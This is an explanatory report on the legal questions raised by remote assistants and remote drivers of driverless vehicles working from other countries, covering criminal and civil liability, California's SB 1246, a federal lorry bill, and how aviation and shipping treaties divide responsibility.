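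When the victim survives, the main remaining charge is under section 7 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974, which requires employees to take reasonable care for anyone their work may affect. Prosecutors rarely use it against individuals if the employer is mainly to blame. In one case the Commission describes, a warehouse driver forgot a handbrake and his vehicle rolled back and killed another driver. He paid a £1,000 fine, and his company paid £275,000 after an appeal.

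The Commission saw no need for a new offence for remote assistants, because section 7 of the 1974 Act already covered those who were clearly negligent. That is reasonable for assistants working in Great Britain, but the Act generally applies only there and in some offshore places, such as oil platforms. It probably does not cover an assistant working in Manila. If it does not, an assistant there whose careless advice causes serious injury to a pedestrian in England may have committed no offence under English law.

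The Commission was more worried that the law is too harsh on remote drivers. A remote driver is responsible for a car's tyres even if the car is in another city and a colleague was supposed to check them. The Commission recommended a defence for remote drivers who work for a licensed company. It would apply if a competent and careful remote driver in the same circumstances, such as a poor signal or a badly designed workstation, would not have known about the problem or would not have avoided the offence. Once a driver produced some evidence for the defence, the prosecution would have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, which would be harder if the workstation and the colleagues who used it were abroad.

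### Are Waymo's assistants drivers?

Because so much depends on whether an overseer counts as a driver, it matters who decides. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher who doubts that advice and driving are clearly separate, analysed Waymo's Senate testimony the day after the hearing. Waymo had said that the car is "always in charge of the dynamic driving task", the engineers' term for the moment-to-moment work of driving. Koopman replied that being in charge of a task is different from doing all of it. In his view, an assistant who tells the car the colour of a traffic light has done part of the driving.

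Koopman suggested that when a Waymo car requests help, it might be treated as dropping for a few tens of seconds from Level 4 automation, in which the car drives itself, to Level 2, in which a human driver is responsible. He also objected to a statement on Waymo's help pages that the car is responsible for its own driving. A car is not a legal person, so it cannot be legally responsible for anything.

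He added that he would love to see Waymo deny in writing that its assistants are drivers. Twelve days after his last update, Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey, "We do not utilize remote drivers." Its reasons were that the car can reject advice, that assistants do not watch the road waiting to intervene, and that requests for help are not meant for avoiding an imminent collision, which the car handles alone. Waymo also noted that TÜV SÜD had considered in its audit whether the job fitted the industry's definition of remote assistance rather than driving.

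The engineering definitions support both sides. SAE International counts recognising and classifying objects as part of the driving task, and the assistant in Novi was doing that when the car on East Oltorf Street sent a query about the school bus. But in SAE's own example of remote assistance, the assistant also classifies an object, an empty bag in the road. The Law Commission adopted SAE's distinction, so on its reading of English law the answer "No" from Novi would probably count as advice. Koopman's broader definition would also cover many people whom nobody now regards as drivers, such as a passenger who tells the person at the wheel that the light has changed.

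The Commission accepted that the distinction can be unclear and said a court would have to decide each case as "a matter of fact and degree". Oxbotica, a developer of self-driving software, had told it that even a person sitting in a modern car only advises electronic systems how to steer and brake. TRL, a transport research organisation, noted that telling a car to make an emergency stop looks very much like braking.

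The Commission also compared remote assistants with people who guide human drivers, such as a marshal who waves a lorry back into a loading bay. The marshal is not driving, and the lorry's driver must answer for trusting the signal, but a driverless taxi has nobody in that position. Koopman is right that calling the overseer an adviser leaves a gap in responsibility, but that doesn't mean the overseer should fill it. An assistant with a few seconds and a set of camera images has little control over how the car uses the reply. The Commission preferred to hold the company responsible for both remote driving and remote assistance, through a licence, so that fewer decisions would depend on which term applied.

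### Which court and which law

The injured pedestrian can seek compensation in a civil claim, which does not depend on a prosecution. Finding a court is usually the easy part. When someone in one EU country injures someone in another, the victim can sue where the "harmful event" occurred. In a 1976 case about a French mine that discharged salt into the Rhine and damaged a Dutch nursery's plants, the European Court of Justice held that this meant the nursery could sue either where the salt was discharged or where the damage occurred. By the same reasoning, a pedestrian hurt in Germany by a remote driver in Estonia could sue in either country. National rules apply to defendants based outside the EU, and German and English courts can both hear claims over injuries suffered on their own territory.

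The court then has to decide which country's law to apply. Courts in most of the EU follow a 2007 regulation known as Rome II, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. Its general rule is to apply the law of the country where the direct damage occurred, even if the act that caused it happened elsewhere, so A's law would apply in the hypothetical case. That law would also determine how much the pedestrian receives, which matters if awards in B are much lower. The rule has exceptions, including one for cases where the victim and the defendant live in the same country.

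Some EU members, including France, instead apply the 1971 Hague Convention on the Law Applicable to Traffic Accidents. The convention also starts with the law of the place of the accident, with exceptions for some accidents involving vehicles registered elsewhere. It does not cover claims against a vehicle's manufacturer, so if a pedestrian blamed both the overseer's advice and the driving software, the two claims might fall under different sets of rules.

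Whatever law governs the claim, the Hague convention requires courts to take account of the traffic rules at the place of the accident, while Rome II refers to the safety rules at the place of "the event giving rise to the liability". This difference hardly mattered when drivers sat in their vehicles, but for a remote overseer, that event could be a keystroke in B. A defendant might then argue that the overseer had followed all of B's rules on training and rest breaks. A court would probably still judge the car's movements by the traffic rules where the car was, because Rome II requires it to consider B's rules only as far as is appropriate. It is hard to be sure without a decided case.

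### Whether the judgment is worth anything

If the pedestrian wins, the company may pay. If it refuses, the court in A can seize its cars and bank accounts there. The judgment is harder to enforce when the only defendants with money are abroad.

Between EU countries this is a small problem, because a judgment from one member state is enforceable in the others without a new trial. Elsewhere it can defeat the claim. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), people exposed to asbestos had won a judgment in Texas against Cape, an English company that had not defended the case. The English Court of Appeal refused to enforce it, because Cape had neither been present in the United States nor submitted to the Texas court's jurisdiction. The court did not count a related company's presence there as Cape's. If B's courts take the same approach, they could also refuse to enforce a foreign judgment against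 a contractor in B that works only for foreign clients.

A newer treaty, the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, makes enforcement easier between the countries that have joined it, which include the EU members and Britain. One ground for enforcing a judgment for physical injury is that the act or omission that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. This ground fits remote work badly. A driver who runs someone over in A has plainly acted there, but an overseer who sends bad advice from B has arguably acted in B. If so, the pedestrian would need another ground, such as the defendant having agreed to the court's jurisdiction.

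The pedestrian could avoid all this by suing where the defendant lives. Harry Dunn's family reached a civil settlement in the United States while the criminal case in England was stalled. But most road accident victims would struggle to organise and pay for a lawsuit on another continent, especially if they did not yet know whether the overseer, the contractor or the company was at fault.

### When the insurer pays first

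In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 already spares many victims this work. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim directly, and the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Compensation for injury is unlimited, though the court can reduce it if the victim was partly to blame. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

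In the hypothetical case, with A as Britain, the car was driving itself and following advice. If the Act covers the car, the pedestrian would claim from its insurer, and the overseer's location would not affect the claim.

The Act does not cover a car while a person is driving it remotely. The Law Commission recommended extending its protection to remote driving, including any gap during a handover between the person and the software. Otherwise a victim might have to work out who had control at the moment of impact, even if an unstable connection had passed control back and forth several times. Paul Erdunast, a barrister who responded to the consultation, pointed out that a victim who sued the wrong party could lose much of any compensation in legal costs. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers argued that the insurer or the manufacturer would always be better placed than the victim to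 obtain the data.

The insurer would then have to deal with the questions about foreign courts and judgments. It has lawyers, and it can settle with the company's other insurers or add terms about remote staff to the policy. It would have little reason to pursue an individual overseer with few assets. It might raise the company's premium, giving the company some incentive to supervise its contractors better. But unless their employer or client acted, the overseer and the contractor might face no consequences, even for serious carelessness.

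Insurance also has no role when a mistake causes no loss, as in the school bus incident on East Oltorf Street. In Austin, the penalty for that kind of violation goes to the car's owner. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that notices for the violations the school district recorded are mailed to Waymo, LLC. The city's police can cite the owner for other moving violations, but each citation requires a sworn statement to the municipal court. Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026) found that the police had issued only six to driverless cars. A court official told Axios that it was hard even to determine which company representative to summon, and that the court had few ways to make a company obey its orders. Waymo says it pays valid tickets.

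## Which places require remote vehicle operators to be inside their borders?

A state that would struggle to breath-test or prosecute an overseer abroad can instead adopt a location rule, which requires overseers to work on its own territory. California enacted one in September 2026, but it covers only remote drivers and does not apply until July 2028. A bill in Congress would also cover people who advise automated lorries, but neither chamber has passed it. Britain has not enacted the ban on driving from abroad that the Law Commission recommended. Waymo could keep its assistants in the Philippines even if all three measures were in force.

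| Rule | Who must be inside the country | Licence required | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's vehicle regulations | Nobody | Any valid driving licence, including a foreign one | In force |
| California's SB 1246 | Remote drivers | One valid for driving in California | Enacted; applies from 1 July 2028 |
| BUILD America 250 Act (federal) | Remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers of automated commercial vehicles | A commercial licence for drivers and assistants | Approved by one House committee |
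| Law Commission proposal (Britain) | Remote drivers, unless they work in a country that helps to enforce British rules | Not part of the location proposal | Not enacted |

### California's April 2026 regulations

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits companies need to run driverless vehicles in the state. On 28 April 2026 it adopted its biggest revision of the permit rules since 2018, and the rules now cover remote assistants for the first time. The definitions in the DMV's *Order to Adopt* follow the engineers' distinction between driving and advising, and add that a remote assistant can give the vehicle new goals.

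The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), which legislative staff wrote for a June hearing, summarises the new duties. Companies must tell the DMV who their remote assistants are, and train and certify them. Assistants and remote drivers must be able to immobilise a vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from the emergency services. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift.

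Remote staff also need a valid driving licence. The DMV told the committee that a foreign licence counts, so the work can take place outside the United States. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines can therefore advise cars in San Francisco, and until July 2028 the licence rule would not stop a company from having someone in Manila steer one. The regulations also bar remote operators who have "negligent operator points" on their licence. California records those points itself, so this check probably reveals little about someone who has only driven in the Philippines.

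The DMV requires a company to submit a safety case before it runs vehicles with nobody on board. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. It must include the average and maximum latency between vehicle and assistant and describe how the company tested that the operation is safe despite the delay. The DMV therefore gets the worst-case figure that Waymo did not give Markey. The rule sets no upper limit on latency, but unlike a location rule, it would reveal a bad connection in Michigan as readily as one in Manila.

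The department also gained more ways to enforce its rules. Before April it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did. It can now reduce a company's fleet, hours or service area. These penalties apply to the company in California, so they work wherever the overseer is.

### How remote assistants dropped out of SB 1246

Senate Bill 1246 began mainly as a response to a power cut. On 20 December 2025, traffic signals across San Francisco went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more on 1,593 occasions. Dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, and the mayor eventually contacted its chief executive. State senator Dave Cortese wrote the bill, and SEIU California, a service workers' union, sponsored it. Most of its provisions concerned how quickly a company must answer the emergency services and clear its cars from the road.

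The March 2026 version also contained a very broad location rule. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), anyone who monitored, advised, supervised or controlled a commercial driverless vehicle in California would have had to be in the United States and hold a California driving licence. The rule also covered "local incident technicians", the people a company sends to a crash or a stranded car. Each breach would have carried a $5,000 penalty, and a company with three or more breaches of the bill could have lost its permit.

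The bill's licence requirement was stricter than its location requirement. Only California residents can get a California licence, so the bill would have excluded Waymo's assistants in Arizona and Michigan as well as those in the Philippines. Waymo would have had to replace all the remote assistants for its Californian cars or persuade them to move to California.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, called the licence requirement an "arbitrary geography-based restriction" that states across the country had rejected, in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Cortese and SEIU argued that the bill's requirements for remote staff would reduce concerns about latency and ensure that staff knew California's traffic laws.

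Reason had the stronger argument about the licence. A California licence shows that its holder once passed a test on the state's rules, possibly decades ago, and a company could give the same test to someone in Phoenix or Manila. The objection is weaker against a requirement to be in the United States, because a national border determines which police and courts can act. But Reason was objecting to the licence, and supporters did not cite police powers in their answer.

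The bill passed the Senate 27–9 in late May with all three roles still covered, but it met more resistance in the Assembly. In the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), staff warned that the US Supreme Court has generally been sceptical of state laws that make residency a condition of employment. They also argued that remote assistants do none of the driving and so should not need an American licence. SEIU replied that driverless vehicles are replacing American drivers, so the new jobs the companies create, including remote assistance, should be in the United States.

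The committee recommended requiring remote drivers and technicians, but not assistants, to hold an American licence. It proposed no change to the rule about where they are located. However, the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), which summarised the amended bill for a hearing on 1 July, listed no location requirement for anybody. The text that the Assembly passed 65–11 on 30 August included one for remote drivers. The governor signed the bill on 30 September, and it became chapter 1021 of the state's 2026 laws.

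### What the enacted law requires

The final rule is one sentence in a new section 38754 of the Vehicle Code. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a legislative tracker's page on the bill, reproduces the full text: "A remote driver shall be located within the United States" and hold a licence that is valid for driving in California and suits the vehicle. There is no equivalent for remote assistants or technicians. The official digest on CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) likewise mentions only remote drivers. (GovBuddy's own summary, at the top of the same page, still describes an early version that covered all three roles.)

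Waymo's assistants in the Philippines can therefore stay there after July 2028, provided that they only assist the cars and do not drive them. No company is known to do the remote driving from abroad that California has banned, but the ban may matter later, for example if a car-hire firm wants to use cheaper drivers in Mexico to deliver cars in Los Angeles.

One trace of the earlier bill survived in the findings at the start of the act, where legislators declared that people "providing remote input" to driverless vehicles must be in the United States, to reduce the risk of longer latency. Opponents of offshore assistance could use this to make only a weak argument that section 38754 covers assistants too, because findings explain a law's purpose and do not impose duties, and the legislature removed assistants from a draft that had named them.

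Who counts as a remote driver is more open to dispute. The act defines the term only for its chapter on emergency response, which does not include section 38754. The definition is also narrow, because it covers only people who perform the "fallback", the response when the automated system cannot carry on. The DMV's definition covers anyone who performs part of the driving task in real time, so a lawyer could use it to revive Koopman's argument that some assistants are driving. A court would probably reject that argument, since the DMV treats giving information or advice as a separate job, but a company with assistants in Manila would want to know before 2028 whether they count as remote drivers.

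Emergencies could also turn an assistant into a driver. When a commercial vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, the act requires its remote staff to be able to help the emergency services move it or shut it down. They may do this by making the vehicle move as an official directs. An assistant in the Philippines who suggested a new path would arguably still be giving advice, but would break the law by steering the vehicle. Waymo may already avoid this problem because it reserves its most direct control tool for its American response team.

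The location rule no longer has its own penalty. The March version set one of $5,000 for putting remote staff in the wrong place. The act lets a city or county seek up to $5,000 when a company fails to send a technician promptly, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency for more than half an hour after an official asks for a technician. The duty to be in the right place falls on the remote driver, not the company, and a driver in Manila would be the hardest person for California to punish. Enforcement will probably depend on the DMV's power over the company's permit.

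Even the licence requirement is looser than its author suggested. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, describes the required licence as a US one, but the act requires one "valid for operation in California". The DMV already accepts foreign licences as valid under its rules for remote staff. If the department reads the new law the same way, someone with a Mexican licence could remotely drive a car in California from Texas but not from Tijuana.

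### The federal bill on automated lorries

The BUILD America 250 Act is a five-year, $580 billion transport funding bill that would also create the first federal framework for automated commercial vehicles. The House transportation committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The full House had not voted, so the article's title, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, is misleading.

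The bill's location clause is much wider than California's. It would require "all remote assistants, driverless operations dispatchers, and remote drivers" to work from the United States or one of its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Remote drivers and assistants would also need a commercial driving licence, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *The BUILD America 250 Act*. Time spent monitoring a vehicle would count towards the legal limit on driving hours. School buses and lorries with hazardous loads would need a human operator on board, so even a remote overseer in the United States would not be enough.

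Sidley thinks the clause probably responds to the recent Senate hearing on remote staff abroad, presumably the one at which Peña disclosed Waymo's Philippine workforce. But the framework covers commercial motor vehicles, which in federal law generally means heavy vehicles, those carrying dangerous loads and those built for larger groups of passengers. An ordinary robotaxi is none of these, so the clause would not apply to the cars that probably prompted it. It would apply to Aurora's driverless lorries, but Aurora already has all its assistants in Texas and Pennsylvania.

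It is also slightly unclear which assistants the bill covers. Peters and colleagues describe the affected group as including remote assistants "performing covered aspects of the dynamic driving task". Under California's definitions, no remote assistant fits that description, because anyone who performs part of the driving is a remote driver. If the federal clause covered only these assistants, it might exclude someone who only answered a query from a lorry's software. However, the words "all remote assistants" in Hoodline's quotation suggest that the clause would cover that person too.

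The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association opposed SB 1246, but its *AVIA BUILD America 250 Letter* (2026) gave the federal bill "strong support". The bill would give the association's members a national standard in place of varying state rules, because it extends the existing federal power to override state laws on commercial vehicle safety. The letter backed the bill as a whole, so it does not show that the industry likes the location clause. It does suggest that companies can accept such a clause if it requires them to move few people.

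By December the bill had almost no chance of passing in its current form. Davis (2026) wrote in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* on 6 November that the full House had never debated it and had fewer than 20 working days left before the new Congress. Obando (2026) reported in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* that Congress had instead extended the existing transport programmes to 11 December. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January.

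The location clause could easily return. Rick Larsen, the Democrat who is due to lead the House transportation committee from January, wants to use the bill as the starting point for a new one. Davis, who writes for the campaign group Transportation for America, wants Larsen to start again, but his complaint is about how the bill spends money on transport, not about remote staff. Congress has also not passed the legislation on remote assistants that Markey was preparing. If it covered passenger cars, a bill of that kind would threaten Waymo's arrangement more directly than the location clause would.

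### Britain and Germany

The Law Commission's proposal is narrower than the American federal bill because it covers people who drive but not those who advise, and it makes exceptions for countries that agree to help enforce British rules. The exceptions follow from the Commission's concern about enforcement. If Estonia agreed to carry out breath tests and hand over suspects, much of the objection to a driver there would disappear. The American rules make no such exceptions, so they treat a centre in Canada the same as one in Belarus.

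Parliament did not include the ban in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which mainly covers self-driving vehicles. The act lets ministers set up a licensing scheme for companies that run vehicles with nobody in charge on board. Ministers could probably use licence conditions to control where remote staff work, without another act of Parliament. The government says it aims to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

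Remote driving within one country does not depend on international agreements. Germany has allowed it on public roads since 1 December 2025 under a five-year trial ordinance.

### Do the stated reasons fit the rules?

In their findings, California's legislators gave latency as their only reason for keeping remote staff in the United States. It fits the enacted rule fairly well. Delay matters most to people who steer, so latency was a poor argument for the March version, which affected assistants most.

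Delay is an even weaker argument for the federal clause, because a dispatcher who assigns lorries to routes does not need a fast connection. The clause would also allow a control centre in Guam, a US territory more than 9,000 kilometres from California, but prohibit one in Tijuana, on California's southern border. If delay were the main concern, a limit in milliseconds would be simpler and would not depend on national borders.

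Safety also depends on whether overseers know the local rules, which was the supporters' other argument in California. The final law does little to ensure this, since it allows a remote driver in Maine who has never visited California but excludes a Californian who has moved to Mexico and still holds a valid licence. The federal bill would do more, because it would require a commercial licence as well as an American location.

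Enforcement is a stronger reason, though SB 1246's supporters made surprisingly little of it. If a remote driver in Arizona injures someone in Los Angeles, California can ask Arizona to arrest and surrender the driver, as American states routinely do. Investigators can interview the driver, and a court can order the employer to hand over its records. If the driver were in Manila, all of this would depend on the Philippine authorities.

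This reason also applies to assistants to some extent. They are less likely to have committed a driving offence, so there may be nobody to arrest, but their evidence can be essential. Federal investigators could reach the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin because that person worked in Michigan. If the request had gone to the Philippines, investigators would have needed the cooperation of Waymo, its contractor or the Philippine government. A location rule for assistants would guarantee this access, but a permit condition requiring the company to produce its staff and records might provide most of it.

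The security argument for a location rule is that someone abroad could misuse camera images or send harmful instructions to vehicles, perhaps under pressure from a foreign government. Markey's office raised plausible concerns about cybersecurity and foreign laws. But a rule designed to address them would cover everyone with access to the system, including software engineers and the firms that store the data. It would probably also distinguish between friendly and hostile countries. Another provision of the BUILD America 250 Act makes that distinction by restricting government purchases of laser sensors from "countries of concern". The location clause has no list of such countries, and it covers dispatchers but doesn't mention engineers.

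Protecting jobs is the best explanation for the broad rules. A legislature that wants to keep work in the United States has reason to cover drivers, assistants and dispatchers alike, and to make no exception for allied countries or good network connections. SEIU said openly that this was one of its aims, and the Teamsters and other unions whose members drive for a living supported SB 1246. The aim is legitimate, although trade agreements may limit how far a legislature can pursue it. It does little to justify the rule for incident technicians in the early versions of SB 1246, since work such as towing a car has to be done on site anyway.

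## How do civil aviation and shipping divide responsibility between countries?

In aviation and shipping, responsibility depends mainly on the nationality of the craft, whereas California's law and the federal bill on automated lorries depend on where the overseer sits. The country that registers an aircraft or a merchant ship must supervise it wherever it goes, and treaties let other countries refuse it entry, inspect it or detain it. Both industries now have international standards under which a country approves the control room as well as the craft, but an inspector from that country still needs permission to enter a control room in another country.

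### The Chicago Convention

Governments began to regulate pilotless flight long before it was practical. The first general air treaty, signed in Paris in 1919, did not mention it, but a 1929 protocol prohibited aircraft from flying without a pilot over another member's territory unless that country gave special authorisation. Article 8 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the basic treaty on international civil aviation, kept the requirement for authorisation. It applies to aircraft flown from the ground, because "without a pilot" means without one on board.

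Article 8 gives the country below the flight a veto. Under article 1, each country has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory, so it can refuse a remotely piloted flight without proving that the flight would be dangerous. (The convention covers civil aircraft, so armed drones raise separate questions.)

Most of the other duties belong to the state of registry, which gives the aircraft its nationality. It certifies that the aircraft is airworthy and issues the pilot's licence or validates a foreign one. Other countries must recognise any of these documents that meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that the convention set up. Under article 12, countries also promise to prosecute people who break the applicable flying rules. The article does not specify which country should prosecute first when the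 pilot and the aircraft are in different countries.

Airlines often lease aircraft registered in countries where they rarely fly, which leaves the country of registration badly placed to supervise the aircraft. Article 83 *bis* of the convention, in force since 1997, lets that country transfer some of its supervisory duties to the country where the airline has its main place of business. It does not provide for a transfer to a country merely because the pilot is there.

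### The standards that became applicable in November 2026

ICAO puts the technical detail in annexes to the convention. Its standards for a remote pilot's licence have applied since 2022, and three more sets of standards became applicable in November 2026.

Freight News' *Progress safety requirements remotely piloted aircraft* (2021) reports that the first set contains certification requirements for remotely piloted aeroplanes and helicopters and for the remote pilot stations that control them. A country therefore approves the station as well as the aircraft, much as it would approve a cockpit.

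The second covers the radio link between the station and the aircraft. An ICAO paper for a radio conference of the International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, describes requirements to authenticate commands and to stop an attacker from recording a genuine command and resending it. According to the paper, ICAO was still working on how well the link must perform.

The third set, part IV of Annex 6, covers the operator. It sets out what a company must do to obtain an operator's certificate for international flights, according to ICAO's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. The ICAO Council adopted it on 18 March 2024. It took effect that July and became applicable on 26 November 2026, according to document seller standart.aero's listing, *Operation of Aircraft. Part IV. International Operations*.

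The gap between those dates gave countries time to change their own laws. ICAO cannot fine a country that fails to do so. A country that finds a standard impracticable must notify ICAO of how its own rules differ, as many routinely do. Airservices Australia's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2026) included the new part of Annex 6 in May, six months before it applied. A company therefore has to check the law of each country on its route.

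The new part of ICAO's *Annex 6* applies only to certificated systems whose operators are authorised to fly internationally, which excludes small camera drones. When the Council adopted it, ICAO said that only the "basic building blocks" of a framework were in place.

### One flight through three countries

In the hypothetical taxi case, the car was in country A, the overseer in B and the company in C. Suppose the company now runs a remotely piloted cargo aircraft that is registered in C and flies over A while its pilot sits in B.

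The company must first apply to A, and also to the country of take-off if that is different. Under ICAO's rules of the air, the application is normally due at least seven days before the flight. ICAO's *Authorization* page supplies a form. The company must attach the aircraft's certificates and the pilot's licence, and say how many pilot stations it will use, where they are and how one will hand over to another. So before A agrees to the flight, it knows that the pilot will be in B, whereas a US senator had to ask Waymo for the equivalent information.

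| Country | Main responsibilities | How it could stop the flight |
|---|---|---|
| A, below the flight | Authorises the flight, controls its airspace and investigates a crash on its territory | Refuse or withdraw permission, or order the aircraft to land |
| B, where the pilot sits | Enforces its own law at the station; the convention gives it no special duty as host | Send police into the station |
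| C, registry and home of the operator | Certifies the aircraft, the station and the operator, and issues or validates the pilot's licence | Suspend any of these documents |

C should inspect the station, because it certifies both the equipment and the operator. But its inspectors would be doing official work on B's territory, so they would need B's consent as well as the company's. Airlines often have their aircraft repaired abroad, so aviation authorities already make agreements to inspect repair stations in each other's countries or to rely on the local authority's inspections. C and B could do the same for a pilot station, but the Chicago Convention does not require them to.

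In an emergency, A would probably act first. Its controllers can order the pilot to land, and a pilot who wants to keep their licence will normally obey. If the pilot refuses, A has few good options. An intercepting fighter pilot would have no pilot on board to signal to, and article 3 *bis* of the convention, as published by ICAO, prohibits the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

B can reach the pilot most easily, but a police raid could make the flight more dangerous. If officers pulled the pilot away from the controls, the aircraft would follow whatever routine its designers had programmed for a lost link. C can suspend the operator's certificate within hours, but this does not bring down an aircraft already in the air.

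If a pilot in B hands over control to a colleague in country D mid-flight, A should already have approved the station in D as part of the application. Using a station that the company had not listed would probably breach A's authorisation. After an accident, investigators would also need an exact record of when control passed, because a difference of a few seconds could determine whether the person at the controls was in B or D.

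If the aircraft crashed in A, A would lead the safety investigation, and C could take part. ICAO's accident rules require any country to give investigators the relevant information it holds if they ask. B would therefore have to share what its officials knew, which is more than it would have to do after a car crash in A. But safety investigators look for causes, and their powers are of little use to a prosecutor. To put the pilot on trial, A would still have to ask B for extradition, just as it would with a remote driver.

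### Small drones in the United States and Europe

National rules matter more for smaller drones. A drone operator from outside the European Union must follow EU drone rules when it flies there, and the authority of the first member state where it plans to fly supervises it. The EU can recognise a pilot's certificate from a non-EU country if the European Commission is satisfied that the country's requirements ensure the same level of safety.

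An operator based in the EU must also involve a second country in riskier flights across a border. It sends that country's authority its existing authorisation, along with any changes it has made for local conditions, and waits for the authority to confirm that the changes are adequate. Both procedures depend mainly on where the operator is based and where the drone flies, not on where the pilot sits.

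Part 107, the basic American rule for small commercial drones, requires the pilot to hold an American certificate. Foreign pilots can obtain one, but they cannot use a foreign drone licence instead. Foreign-registered drones also need permission from the Department of Transportation. Part 107 does not explicitly require the pilot to be in the United States, but the pilot must be able to see the drone even if an observer is watching it, which rules out flying it from a distant country. Flights beyond visual range need separate permission.

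### Flag, port and coastal states

Shipping divides responsibility differently. The flag state, the country that registered the ship, is mainly responsible for the ship's condition, its crew and the investigation of serious accidents. Port states can inspect foreign ships that call at their ports and detain unsafe ones. Coastal states have authority over the sea near their shores, including a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles.

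A coastal state has less control over a passing ship than a country has over an aircraft above it. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, which lets them cross the territorial sea without permission as long as they do not threaten the coastal state's peace, order or security. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) also prevents that state from regulating how foreign ships are built or crewed, except to apply generally accepted international rules.

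It is unclear what this means for a ship with nobody on board. A coastal state could argue that the accepted rules assume a crew on the ship, so a crewless ship breaks them. The shipowner could reply that the flag state has approved an equally safe arrangement. During the negotiations on autonomous ships, one government insisted on its right to regulate their entry into its waters, according to the main volume of the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The argument hardly matters for a ship entering a port, because countries can generally set conditions for using their ports.

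Article 94 of UNCLOS requires a flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Access to the Logbook* (2026), Cedric Pfeiler explains that this is a duty to make a serious effort, not to guarantee a result. The flag state has to set rules, monitor whether the operator follows them and act when it does not. Much of the evidence is on board when a ship is conventional, but it may be on a server in another country when the ship is remotely operated.

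### The 2026 code for autonomous ships

The IMO adopted its International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships on 21 May 2026 and announced it the same day (IMO, 2026). The code took effect on 1 July. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* describes it as non-mandatory. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) says it "entered into force", which makes it sound more binding than it is. Governments can choose whether to follow the code, but existing treaties on safety at sea still bind them.

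The code applies mainly to cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. It covers ships that still have a crew if software or people elsewhere have taken over work that the crew would otherwise do. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* noted that the draft also covered crewed ships.

The full text, in the annexes to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), keeps the tradition of having one person in command. Every ship should have a human master, even when it navigates itself. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time. A master who takes over must first have enough time to understand the situation.

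This differs sharply from remote assistance for cars. Waymo draws its assistants from a pool, so no one person is responsible for a car throughout its journey. The code's approach makes it easier to identify who was in charge when something went wrong, but would be expensive to copy for a large fleet of taxis.

The remote centre needs its own certificate for each ship it operates. The flag state, or an organisation it authorises, issues the certificate after an inspection and tests of the centre's equipment. Further surveys follow at regular intervals. The ship carries a list of its approved centres, and any change to the list should prompt another survey of the ship.

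When one centre hands a ship over to another, the two must not be able to control it at the same time, and there must be no gap in which nobody controls it. Both the ship and the centre must show clearly who has control. If an intruder compromises a centre, the ship should either enter a safe state planned in advance or come under the control of a secure location.

The code has less detail about the country where the centre is. A centre should be at a "suitable location", and its location should not affect its ability to control the ship. The certificate has a space for the centre's address, but the chapters on certificates, staffing and remote operations contain no special procedure for a centre outside the flag state and don't require the host country to admit the flag state's inspectors.

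Before the code was adopted, some delegates were unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates for trials. The IMO report of that discussion does not mention the centre's host country as an option. The final text assigns the task to "the Administration", which in the main treaty on safety at sea means the flag state's government.

The IMO plans to adopt a binding version in 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this schedule unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee planned to begin designing a trial period for the voluntary code in December 2026, so there is little experience yet of how governments apply it.

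### A centre in another country

People already operate small vessels from other countries. In 2022 the British company SEA-KIT surveyed an undersea volcano in Tonga with a 12-metre uncrewed boat, *Maxlimer*, operated from Essex, about 16,000 kilometres away. The boat was far below the code's minimum size, but the IMO now invites governments to apply the code to smaller vessels where practicable.

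One centre can also supervise several vessels. *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* (Haagensen, 2026) describes how the survey company Ocean Infinity does this for coastal surveillance in the Middle East. The vessels may have nobody aboard, but staff in a control centre on shore monitor them and intervene when necessary.

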